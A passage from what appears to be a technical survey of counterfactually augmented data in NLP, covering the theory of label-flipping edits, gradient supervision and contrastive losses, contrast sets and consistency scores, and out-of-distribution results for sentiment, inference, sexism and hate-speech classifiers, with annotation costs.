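| The same, with noise of variance 4 on x₁ | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| The same, with noise of variance 1 on both features | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Noise of variance 1 on x₁, after intervening on x₁ | 0.67 | 0 |
| Opinion determines text, exact measurement | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| The same, with noise of variance 1 on x₁ | 0.45 | 0.18 |
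| Exact measurement, after intervening on the opinion | 0.67 | 0 |

Both versions predict the same benefit, but the anticausal one lets the editor make any change that would naturally accompany the new opinion, even to a word that is not itself a reason for the label. Joshi and He use the anticausal version because they think it describes how people produce most data for sentiment analysis and NLI.

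In the table, adding noise to x₁ shifts weight to x₂, and adding noise to x₂ once x₁ is noisy shifts weight back. If the words that editors change correspond to x₁, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do especially badly on OOD tests. Replacing the unedited words should lower accuracy on the original source but do relatively little harm elsewhere, and might even help. Kaushik and colleagues tested these predictions on film reviews and NLI pairs, and the results mostly fit.

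Kaushik and colleagues don't claim that the model fully explains what revised examples do. It has two separate features, while a review has hundreds of words whose meanings depend on one another, and nobody knows which variables or causal links would describe a review properly. They offer the model as a useful abstraction that makes two ways of thinking about the method precise and suggests experiments.

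### Moving every robust feature to the other class

Joshi and He derive the ideal edit in their model, where the robust features have mean yμᵣ and the spurious ones yμₛ. They treat an edit as a shift that turns an example (x, +1) into (x + z, −1), and an example with the opposite label moves in the opposite direction. For a positive example, the shift of the robust features that best fits the opposite label is −2μᵣ, which moves the mean of those features from μᵣ to −μᵣ, their mean in negative examples.

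If every edit makes this shift in all the robust features and leaves the spurious ones alone, regression on the pooled data gives

w = [Σᵣ⁻¹μᵣ, 0]

where Σᵣ is the covariance matrix of the robust features. The same formula describes the best classifier that uses no spurious features at all. The editors never need to know what the spurious features are, since anything they leave alone loses its association with the label.

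In the earlier example with one robust feature, one spurious feature, and all means and variances equal to 1, regression on the originals gave both features a weight of 1/3. After complete edits, the robust feature has a weight of 1/2 and the spurious feature has a weight of 0. The mean squared error on the original source rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But if the spurious feature points the other way in a new source, with μₛ = −1, the model trained on originals has an error of 1.22, while the model trained on edited data still has an error of 1/2. This trade-off is much better than in the model with the confounder, because the spurious feature was as informative as the robust one and the original model gave them equal weight.

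The size of the shift matters too. Suppose that editors only tone down the reviews, moving the robust feature by 1.5 instead of 2. The spurious feature still has no correlation with the label in the pooled data, but regression gives it a weight of about −0.06, with 0.47 on the robust feature, because the weaker revisions leave a small correlation between the two features. So a word can be perfectly balanced between the labels and still receive some weight when a model considers it together with other words. It matters more that the edits cover all the robust features, since the regression can't distinguish any that the editors leave alone from spurious ones.

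A similar argument supports edits that keep the label and change a spurious feature directly. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, consider clinical notes in which a caregiver's writing style correlates with the diagnosis, because patients with certain conditions go to certain caregivers. Their ideal training set contains each patient's note in the style of every caregiver. With N notes and K caregivers, the classifier h minimises the average loss

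(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

where xᵢ(c) is the note that caregiver c would have written about patient i. Style and diagnosis are independent in this set. The researchers prove that the best classifier for such data also has the best worst-case accuracy over all possible links between style and diagnosis. The guarantee requires someone to name the spurious attribute in advance and to imitate every style accurately. Label-flipping edits require neither, but the editor has to find everything that makes the label correct.

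### Using the direction of an edit

None of these arguments depends on the model being told which revision belongs to which original. Ordinary training pools and shuffles the examples, so the pairing is lost. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that this discards useful information. Two points with different labels show that the class boundary runs somewhere between them, but many boundaries satisfy that condition. The difference between the points also indicates which way the boundary should face.

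Their method, gradient supervision, works on vectors that represent the texts. Let xᵢ be the vector of a negative review and xⱼ that of its positive revision. The gradient of the classifier at xᵢ, written gᵢ = ∇ₓf(xᵢ), is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the positive score fastest. The target direction is the edit itself, ĝᵢ = xⱼ − xᵢ. The extra loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

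L_GS = 1 − (gᵢ · ĝᵢ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖ĝᵢ‖)

The loss term L_GS is 0 when the model's gradient points in the same direction as the edit and 1 when the two are at right angles. Training minimises L_main + λL_GS, where L_main is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of L_GS. The reason for adding L_GS comes from a linear approximation, f(xⱼ) ≈ f(xᵢ) + gᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient at xᵢ. For a gradient of a given length, the predicted score changes most when the gradient points along the edit. The approximation is reasonable only if the two texts are close together.

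If a negative review has a robust feature of −1 and a spurious feature of 1, and a revision changes the robust feature to 1, the edit is (2, 0). A linear classifier's gradient equals its weights at every input. With weights of 1/3 and 1/3, the gradient is at 45 degrees to the edit and L_GS is about 0.29. With weights of 1/2 and 0, the gradient is parallel to the edit and L_GS is 0. A single pair is therefore enough to penalize the spurious weight, whereas pooling removes that weight only as the associations balance out over many examples. Computing L_GS requires two additional backward passes per batch.

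Teney and colleagues tested the method on the revised film reviews and NLI pairs, using small networks that ignored word order. For sentiment, the classifier averaged the word vectors of a review's first 32 tokens, so its input excluded any later edits. The table gives accuracy in percent. Twitter, Amazon, Yelp and MultiNLI (a more varied collection of NLI pairs) are OOD tests.

| Test data | Pooling | Gradient supervision | The same with random pairs |
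|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| Revised film reviews | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| Amazon | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Twitter | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| Original SNLI pairs | 39.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| Revised SNLI pairs | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| MultiNLI | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

The gains over pooling range from about 1 to 5 points. In the last column, the researchers kept the extra loss but paired examples at random, to check whether the gains came from the true pairs. For sentiment, performance collapsed, mostly to the level of guessing. This shows that wrong directions do harm, which is unsurprising since λ was 20 and the extra loss dominated training, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the right directions. The comparison is more informative for NLI, where λ was only 0.01. Random pairs produced 3.3 of the 4.4 points gained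 on MultiNLI, so most of that improvement had little to do with the edits, but they produced only 1.3 of the 5.3 points gained on the original SNLI pairs.

Teney and colleagues' cleanest evidence comes from a network they trained to list the objects in photographs. Each training pair contained a photograph and a copy from which software had removed an object. Gradient supervision raised average precision from 56.0 to 57.7 percent on edited pictures with combinations of objects that never occurred in training. With random pairs, precision was 56.1 percent.

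### Contrastive losses

Gradient supervision reduces the weight a model puts on everything the editor left unchanged, including any robust features. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite concern, that the model will rely too heavily on the edited features. A seed and its revision share their unedited features, so only the edited ones can separate the two. Putting more weight on those is therefore the easiest way to reduce cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. To encourage the model to use the rest of the text as well, *PairCFR* adds a contrastive loss, which moves the internal representations of same-label texts together and those of different-label texts apart.

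For a text i, let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between its representation and that of text j. With p standing for a text with the same label, the loss is the average over all such p of

−log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(sᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ/τ)) ]

The sum runs over the texts n in the batch that have a different label from i, including the revision of i. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. The total loss is λL_CL + (1 − λ)L_CE, where L_CL is the contrastive loss and L_CE is cross-entropy.

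Suppose τ is 0.5 and a positive review has a similarity of 0.8 to another positive review, 0.9 to its own negative revision, and 0.1 to an unrelated negative review. The revision is the most similar because it shares most of the wording. The fraction inside the logarithm is 4.95/(4.95 + 6.05 + 1.22), or about 0.41, which gives a loss of 0.90. If training lowers the revision's similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.40. At the start, the loss is about five times as sensitive to the revision's similarity as to the unrelated review's, so training pushes strongly to separate the review from its revision.

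The unrelated reviews are meant to balance the emphasis on the edits. They differ from the first review in many features, including ones that no editor touched, and the model can use all of these to tell them apart. A larger batch contains more unrelated reviews, so it puts less emphasis on the edits. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with batch size and then levelled off or fell slightly.

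They trained models with and without the loss, and with and without pairing, to separate the two effects. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over four out-of-distribution (OOD) tests for sentiment and five for NLI. "Paired" means that an original and its revisions were always in the same batch. RoBERTa is the stronger of the two language models.

| Training on the revised data | BERT, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, NLI |
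|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, cross-entropy only | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| Paired, cross-entropy only | 86.6 | 53.5 | 87.8 | 66.0 |
| Paired, with gradient supervision | 86.6 | 54.2 | 88.1 | 65.1 |
| Shuffled, with contrastive loss | 87.2 | 54.2 | 89.1 | 65.3 |
| Paired, with contrastive loss | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

Gradient supervision does less well here than in the original study. Most of its small advantage over pooling also appears when pairs are simply put in the same batch, and for RoBERTa on NLI it does worse than that simpler change. With a third language model, T5, it lowered the sentiment average from 88.1 to 86.2 percent. Gradient supervision may help less here because these models already represent text well enough that the direction of an edit adds little, or because the linear approximation is less accurate in a deep network than in an average of word vectors.

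Combining the contrastive loss with pairing gives the best result in every column, 1.3 to 3.0 points above plain pooling. It is less certain how much of this gain depends on revised examples. Qiu and colleagues also tested a contrastive method without revised examples, using only originals and copies made by translating them into another language and back. With RoBERTa, this method reached 89.3 percent on sentiment and 65.9 percent on NLI, within a point of their own method. With BERT, it reached only 85.8 and 52.4 percent, so the revised pairs contributed more there.

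Leaving neutral pairs out of the contrastive loss raised BERT's average on NLI from 53.9 to 55.6 percent. Neutral hypotheses have little in common except that the premise neither entails nor contradicts them, so there may be no good reason to give them similar representations.

A contrastive loss can also compare a text with two edited copies of it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues, in *C2L* (2022), have a program mask one word at a time. In x⁻ it masks a word that seems to decide the label, as when "the movie was boring" loses "boring", and in x⁺ it masks some other word. With d as the distance between representations, the loss is

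max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

The contrastive loss is zero once the masked copy x⁻, which lacks the decisive word, is at least 1 farther from the original than the other copy is. The masked copy has no clear label, so pooling could not use it as an ordinary training example, but the contrastive loss needs only its distance from the original.

The program looks for the decisive word among those to which the classifier is most sensitive. A language model proposes four substitutes for each, and the word qualifies if the classifier's labels for the four versions split evenly. The method raised BERT's accuracy on revised film reviews from 89.3 to 92.6 percent without any revised examples in training. A contrastive loss on ordinary texts with the same and different labels reached 90.4 percent, so the choice of edits accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. On revised NLI pairs, accuracy rose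 from 52.7 to 54.5 percent, which is less than the variation between training runs, and accuracy on the original pairs fell by about a point.

### Agreement about where to look

Another way to use a pair is to tell the model which words the edit changed. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, apply this to a classifier that first selects a subset of the words and then predicts the label from those alone. Their revisions come from a program that masks the words it considers decisive and fills the gaps to suit the opposite label. Let z mark the words that the classifier selects in the original and z̃ those it selects in the revision. The extra loss is

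‖z − z*‖² + ‖z̃ − z̃*‖²

where z* marks the words that the program masked and z̃* those that it inserted or substituted. Pooling tells the classifier what the two labels are, and this term adds where the evidence for each one lies.

The extra loss term raised accuracy on four OOD sentiment tests by 0.2 to 0.6 points compared with pooling the same machine-made revisions, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. On revised film reviews the gain was 1.3 points. In NLI, the term lowered accuracy on human-revised pairs from 71.6 to 67.0 percent, while accuracy rose on some of the other tests and fell on others. The selected words matched human rationales somewhat better. But z* comes from a program's guess about which words matter, and where the guess is wrong, the extra loss trains the classifier to repeat the mistake.

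## Results on data from other sources

Researchers have used two tests to see whether revised examples improve a model. One uses revised test examples, which people wrote under the same instructions as the revised training examples. The other is an OOD test on text that nobody edited, such as tweets or restaurant reviews. The gains are usually much larger on the first. *SALAD* compares RoBERTa-large models trained to detect sexism on original messages alone and on those messages plus human revisions. With the revisions, accuracy rose from 49.2 to 91.8 percent on revised messages and from 81.0 to 83.1 percent on texts from another source. The training set with revisions was also larger.

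### Contrast sets

Revised test examples were useful for evaluation before anyone trained on similar ones. If a dataset has annotation artifacts, its training and test sets usually share them, so a model that relies on them does well on both. Gardner and colleagues therefore proposed that the creators of a dataset should edit some of its test examples by hand. For a test example x, they consider all the inputs near it together with their correct labels:

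{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures distance and ε is a small number. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually one in which y′ differs from the label of x. Text has no good formula for d, so experts judge what counts as a small change. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it labels every example correctly, and its consistency score is the share of sets on which it is consistent.

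Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, most of which they had helped create. They did not look at any model's predictions while editing, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples required about 17 to 50 hours. The models in the table were at or near the state of the art in 2020 and had been trained only on the original data. All scores are percentages, and the consistency score counts the original example as part of each set.

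| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word a prepositional phrase belongs to (parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

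The edited examples were not much harder for people. On film reviews, researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3 percent on originals and 93.9 percent on edited versions. Across the four datasets they checked, the largest drop was 6.8 points.

RoBERTa scored 68.7 percent on the deliberately difficult questions of Khashabi and colleagues, and only slightly better on the BoolQ questions of Gardner and colleagues, who had no model to work against. The workers' search for difficult questions may therefore explain less of the drop than one would expect.

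Measuring consistency can reveal failures that accuracy doesn't show. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The parser rarely got both versions of a sentence right. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it attached the phrase mainly based on the words before it, and almost never changed the attachment when the phrase changed.

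BERT misjudged 6.2 percent of the original film reviews and 15.8 percent of the edited ones. These add up to 22.0 percent, almost exactly the 22.2 percent of pairs in which it made at least one mistake, so it hardly ever misjudged both versions of a review. There are only two labels and the edit flips the correct one, so a mistake on only one version means that BERT gave both the same label. Its prediction therefore stayed the same after the edit in about a fifth of the pairs.

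A consistency score is hard to interpret without the accuracy, as Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, point out. Suppose a model answers a of the 2n examples in n pairs correctly. If its errors fall at random, the probability that it gets both examples right in exactly c pairs is

P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. With five pairs and eight correct answers, the two errors can fall in 45 different ways. In 5 of them both errors are in the same pair, which leaves four pairs fully correct. In the other 40 they are in different pairs, which leaves three. Johnson and Marasović define relative consistency as the probability that an equally accurate model with random errors would be no more consistent than the model in question. Here it is 100 percent for a model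 with four correct pairs and 89 percent for one with three.

Johnson and Marasović applied relative consistency to some of the 2020 results. The parser's average accuracy was 55.3 percent. At that accuracy, random errors would have produced a consistency of about 30 percent, but the parser's was 17.3 percent, so its relative consistency was close to zero. A reading comprehension model had almost the same consistency, 17.6 percent, but its accuracy was only 40.1 percent, and its relative consistency was 97.8 percent. The calculation assumes all examples are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false in practice.

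A contrast set can show that a model makes errors near a test example, but it can't show that the model makes none, because the experts who write the set can't think of every possible edit. The quality of the edits also matters. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), classifiers often did better on contrast sets written by the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test set, which suggests that those edits were too easy.

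High scores on revised test examples are also harder to interpret when the model was trained on revisions from the same collection. Gardner and colleagues kept similar edits out of the training data because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. A model trained on CAD can score well on such a test because it responds better to sentiment, because it has learned how these workers edit, or both.

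### Film reviews, tweets and product reviews

In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues tested models on both original and revised reviews. After training on 1,700 original reviews, BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4 percent on originals to 82.2 percent on revisions, while the linear model's fell from 80.0 to 51.0. BERT therefore had less room to improve on revised reviews. The researchers suggest that the much larger body of text BERT had already learned from may have contained fewer of the misleading patterns.

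For the OOD tests they used three sources:

- Amazon reviews of beauty products, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software
- tweets from a 2017 competition in sentiment analysis
- Yelp reviews, mostly of local businesses

The comparison used two training sets of equal size, one with 3,400 original film reviews and the other (the augmented data) with 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. Each cell of the table gives the percent accuracy after training on the originals, followed by the percent accuracy after training on the augmented data. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads a text in both directions and had no earlier training. The ELMo model adds word representations learned from a large body of text.

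| Model | Original film reviews | Revised film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 85.1 → 83.7 | 54.3 → 87.3 | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 → 86.1 | 48.2 → 91.2 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 → 81.5 | 59.6 → 92.0 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 82.4 → 85.0 | 61.1 → 92.0 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
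| BERT | 90.2 → 88.5 | 86.1 → 95.1 | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The augmented data gave better results in 14 of the 15 OOD comparisons. The exception was ELMo, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points, while naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM gained between 8 and 17.

Models that improved more on revised reviews did not reliably improve more on the three outside sources. ELMo improved by 30.9 points on revised reviews but by an average of only 1.7 points on the outside sources. For the linear model, these gains were 33.0 and 4.5 points respectively. BERT improved by 9.0 points on revised reviews, yet its average gain on the outside sources, 4.3 points, was about the same as the linear model's.

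Part of the weaker models' improvement may come from the unequal numbers of positive and negative texts in the three outside test sets. If 80 percent of the reviews in a test set are positive, a model can gain accuracy by predicting "positive" more often, even if it is no better at recognizing sentiment. In their later paper, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of both labels. The table gives the gain from augmented data in percentage points, with the result on the original test sets before the slash and the result on the balanced ones after it.

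| Source | Linear (SVM) | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.4 / 4.8 | 15.7 / 4.3 | 5.1 / 3.3 |
| Twitter | 5.3 / 3.7 | 9.3 / 8.7 | 3.6 / 10.2 |
| Yelp | 5.8 / 3.7 | 12.1 / 4.0 | 4.1 / 2.3 |

Naive Bayes's gain shrank by about three-quarters on Amazon and two-thirds on Yelp. A modified Bi-LSTM gained 2.5 points on Amazon, 7.5 on Twitter and 1.7 on Yelp, much less than the original gained in the first test. But every model still did better with the augmented data on every source, by 1.7 to 4.8 points on Amazon and Yelp.

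BERT's gain of 10.2 points on Twitter is probably too high. It scored 72.6 percent after training on 3,400 originals, but 76.4 percent after training on only 1,700. More data of the same kind should not make a model that much worse, so the lower score may reflect an unlucky training run. The gain would be 6.4 points if measured against the higher score.

A newer and stronger model gained less consistently. In 2025, *SALAD* trained RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, on the same film reviews. Trained on the originals alone, it already classified 92.3 percent of the revised reviews correctly. Adding the human revisions doubled the training data and raised accuracy from 79.4 to 88.7 percent on SST-2, a set of short texts, and from 73.0 to 80.7 percent on tweets. But it lowered accuracy on two sources where the model had few errors left to correct, from 94.9 to 92.2 percent on Yelp and from 95.2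 to 94.3 percent on food reviews.

The same researchers also tried much cheaper extra data. They copied each original review and its label, then randomly inserted, deleted or swapped some words and replaced others with synonyms. The model trained with these copies did slightly better than the one trained with human revisions on all four outside sources, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. So the improvement from the revisions on two of those sources did not depend on flipping labels.

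### Replacing words with noise

The accuracy results so far don't show whether the editors found the words that matter. If they did, the linear model with a confounder predicts that replacing the edited words with random ones should lower accuracy most on data from other sources, while replacing the other words might even raise it.

Kaushik and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the 1,700 original reviews. They used the revisions only to identify which words the editors had changed. They then replaced a growing share of either the edited or the unedited words in the originals, trained models on the altered reviews, and tested them on intact text. They averaged the results over five runs.

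They also asked whether a program could find the important words without an editor. One method used attention, the weights a neural network assigns to words when it combines them into a prediction. Another method, saliency, used gradients to measure how strongly the prediction depends on each word. The table gives accuracy in percent after the researchers replaced all the words in each group.

| Words replaced in training | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
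|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Edited words | 76.7 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| Unedited words | 78.0 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| Words chosen by attention | 83.6 | 75.9 | 90.3 | 68.9 |
| Words not chosen by attention | 77.3 | 74.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| Words chosen by saliency | 77.5 | 72.2 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Words not chosen by saliency | 79.1 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

The same paper elsewhere gives 80.0 percent as the SVM's accuracy on film reviews without noise, so the changes in accuracy are safer to interpret than the starting level. The SVM's changes fit the prediction well. Noise on the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and by more than 28 on Yelp, where it fell almost to chance. Noise on the unedited words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, even though those words make up most of the training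 text.

The SVM's accuracy on revised film reviews changed even more. Removing the unedited words from the training data raised it from 51.8 to 74.3 percent, even though that data included no revised reviews. Removing the edited words instead lowered it to 17.1 percent, far below chance. The model could then learn only from words that stay the same when the label flips, so it tended to give each revised review the label of its original.

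BERT fits the prediction only in part. Noise on the unedited words lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points on Yelp and 14.4 on Amazon. Noise on the edited words lowered it more, by 31.4 and 20.1 points. Smaller amounts of noise on the unedited words raised accuracy. With 30 percent of them replaced, it rose from 83.7 to 85.1 percent on Yelp and from 76.2 to 79.2 percent on Amazon. BERT interprets words in context, so filling a review with random words probably makes it harder for the model to learn from the opinions that remain. The SVM ignores word order and does not have this problem.

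By contrast, replacing the words chosen by attention did less harm than replacing all the others, both on film reviews and on Yelp. BERT became more accurate on film reviews when the chosen words were replaced. Its Yelp accuracy dropped unusually sharply, from 85.4 percent with 90 percent of the chosen words replaced to 68.9 percent with all of them replaced. Saliency was no better than attention at finding words that matter especially on data from other sources. Both methods identify what a trained network uses, which can include spurious features.

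Results for marked rationales were closer to those for edits. Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reviews and highlighted phrases that Zaidan and colleagues had collected in 2007. These reviews are longer, so Kaushik's team replaced BERT with Longformer, a similar model for long texts. Noise on all the highlighted words lowered Longformer's accuracy on Yelp by 26.4 points, and noise on all the other words lowered it by 3.9. The main text of the paper gives the second figure as a gain, but the detailed results show accuracy falling from 88.6 to 84.7 percent. The difference was smaller for the SVM, which lost 16.9 and 14.6 points. The SVM's gap was larger when only half the words in each group were replaced. Its accuracy on Yelp was then 68.8 percent with noise on highlighted words and 77.4 percent with noise elsewhere, compared with 76.2 percent without noise.

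People can therefore identify words that are useful across sources by editing or highlighting them. This supports the assumption behind revised examples, but it isn't direct evidence that training on revisions teaches a model to use those words. It also doesn't show that the words cause the label. Words such as "excellent" are common in reviews of all kinds, so a model without them would do badly on Yelp whether or not they cause the label.

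### The same test on sentence pairs

The prediction holds more weakly for natural language inference (NLI). Kaushik and colleagues used highlighted rationales from SNLI rather than edits. They kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words or word pieces, so that they could add noise gradually. No neutral pair had that many, so only entailment and contradiction pairs remained, in equal numbers.

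Adding noise to all the highlighted words, or rationales, lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 91.6 to 71.9 percent and its accuracy on the two parts of MultiNLI by 22.3 and 25.4 points. Adding noise to all the other words lowered accuracy to 85.4 percent on SNLI and by 4.8 and 5.1 points on the two parts of MultiNLI. Noise outside the rationales thus lowered OOD accuracy instead of raising it, though by much less than noise on the rationales did.

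Many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words, so noise on the rationales also destroyed more text. The researchers ran a second version with pairs in which the two word counts were within 30 percent of each other.

| Test data | No noise | Noise on rationales | Noise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.0 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as its training data | 74.1 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
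| MultiNLI, other genres | 76.1 | 54.4 | 61.1 |

With similar amounts of noise, the gap is much smaller. Noise outside the rationales lowered scores by 15.1 points on SNLI and by 12.2 and 15.0 points on MultiNLI, so it did about as much harm on the new source as on the old one. One likely reason is that sentence pairs contain few unnecessary words. A reader who knows that "indoors" and "soccer field" are the important words still needs the rest of the sentences to see how they relate.

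### Sexism and hate speech

In 2021, Sen and colleagues looked for similar benefits in classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They excluded revised examples from every test set because earlier work had found that models trained on revisions do well on them. For sentiment and hate speech, they replaced half of the original training examples with an equal number of revisions. For sexism, where every revision is non-sexist, revisions made up a quarter of the data.

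For sentiment, the outside test set was tweets; for sexism, it was posts from a 2021 competition; and for hate speech, it was tweets about immigrants and women. The table gives macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The first figure in each cell is for training on originals alone, and the second is for training with revisions.

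| Task | BERT, same source | BERT, other source | Logistic regression, same source | Logistic regression, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

Every score falls on the original source and rises on the other. The linear models predict this trade-off, though some of the loss may come from having fewer original examples. The loss is sometimes larger than the gain. On hate speech, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost 0.20 on the original source and gained 0.08 on the other. BERT's best result was for sexism, but its improved score of 0.66 is still far below the 0.81 it reached on the original source.

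Training with revisions did not make the classifiers clearly better at ignoring changes that don't affect the label. When Sen and colleagues replaced words in the hate-speech test set with synonyms, BERT's score fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with revisions in its training data, and from 0.98 to 0.96 without them. For sentiment and sexism, scores fell slightly less for the models trained with revisions.

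The researchers also inspected the words that logistic regression weighted most heavily. When trained on the originals, the model gave high weight to words such as "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. When trained with revisions, it put more weight on evaluative words, gender words and slurs. This helps explain the better scores on other sources, but relying on gender words could also mislead a sexism classifier, since most mentions of women are not sexist.

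Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) examined this risk in a follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They measured false positive and false negative rates on the posts in the outside test sets that contained gender words or terms for social groups. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of sexist or hateful posts that it misses.

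| BERT classifier | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, originals only | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Sexism, with revisions | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Hate speech, originals only | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Hate speech, with revisions | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The sexism test contained 1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless posts. Training on the revised examples led the classifier to catch about 365 more sexist posts but wrongly flag about 220 more harmless ones. Its overall score improved because it made fewer errors in total. For a platform that deletes flagged posts, the extra false positives could matter more than the score, particularly if they include posts by people describing sexism they have experienced.

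This may be partly because most of the workers' revisions to sexist messages changed a gender word. If a revised message is labeled non-sexist and no longer mentions women, it strengthens the link between "women" and sexism in the training data. Sen and colleagues found that models trained only on such direct edits tended to have the highest false positive rates. For hate speech, mixing direct edits with other kinds, such as negations, reduced the false positive rate without lowering the F1 score.

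The false positive rate rose in some cases, but on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech classifiers, BERT's rate fell from 0.24 to 0.08 after training with revisions. Its macro F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.88. The model trained on originals had flagged friendly statements about minorities as hateful, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate-speech revisions had changed positive or negative words, so many training examples paired a group's name with praise.

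## Comparisons with ordinary examples at equal size and cost

The money spent on revised examples could instead buy ordinary ones, but the work it would pay for depends on the task. Film reviews already exist in large numbers, so the alternative to revising one is to label another, if it needs a label at all. NLI pairs rarely occur naturally, so the alternative is usually to have someone write a new hypothesis. Most question-answering datasets likewise need someone to write new questions.

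### Prices and times

Few studies report what their edits cost. The table gives the available figures, with a dash where a paper gives none.

| Work | Price | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a film review | $0.65 | about 5 minutes | Kaushik and colleagues |
| Revising an NLI sentence | $0.65 | about 4 minutes | Kaushik and colleagues |
| Checking a revised NLI pair | $0.15 | – | Kaushik and colleagues |
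| Revising an NLI hypothesis | $0.75 | – | *CORE* |
| Revising a yes/no question | $0.20 | – | Khashabi and colleagues |
| Writing a contrast example (experts) | – | 1 to 3 minutes for most tasks, 15 for parsing | Gardner and colleagues |

The prices partly reflect different wages. The workers who revised film reviews earned about $7.80 an hour, slightly more than the U.S. federal minimum wage of $7.25. The *CORE* researchers aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, and at that rate a five-minute revision would cost $1.25. Experts worked faster than crowd workers but cost more per hour.

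A finished revision also costs more than a single edit. Two workers revised each film review and the researchers kept at most one version, so each published revision cost about $1.30. For NLI, one edit and three checks cost $1.10 at the listed prices, though the real figure was probably lower. At those prices, 5,000 revised reviews and 10,000 revised and checked NLI pairs would have cost $14,250, but Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778.14 in total. Some payments presumably covered more than one pair.

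### Reviews that need only a label

Extra film reviews are almost free. The labels in IMDb come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a researcher who wants another 1,700 labelled reviews can take them from the collection. Most other text has no rating, so someone has to read it and choose a label. Labelling should take less time than revising, because an editor must also read the text before changing it. If a label cost $0.15, as an NLI check does, one revision would cost as much as four labels. Reviews take longer to read than sentence pairs, so the real number of labels per revision may be smaller.

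In the sentiment comparison published with their dataset, Kaushik and colleagues matched the number of examples but not their cost. They again used equal numbers in their later paper, although they noted that collecting revisions could be expensive.

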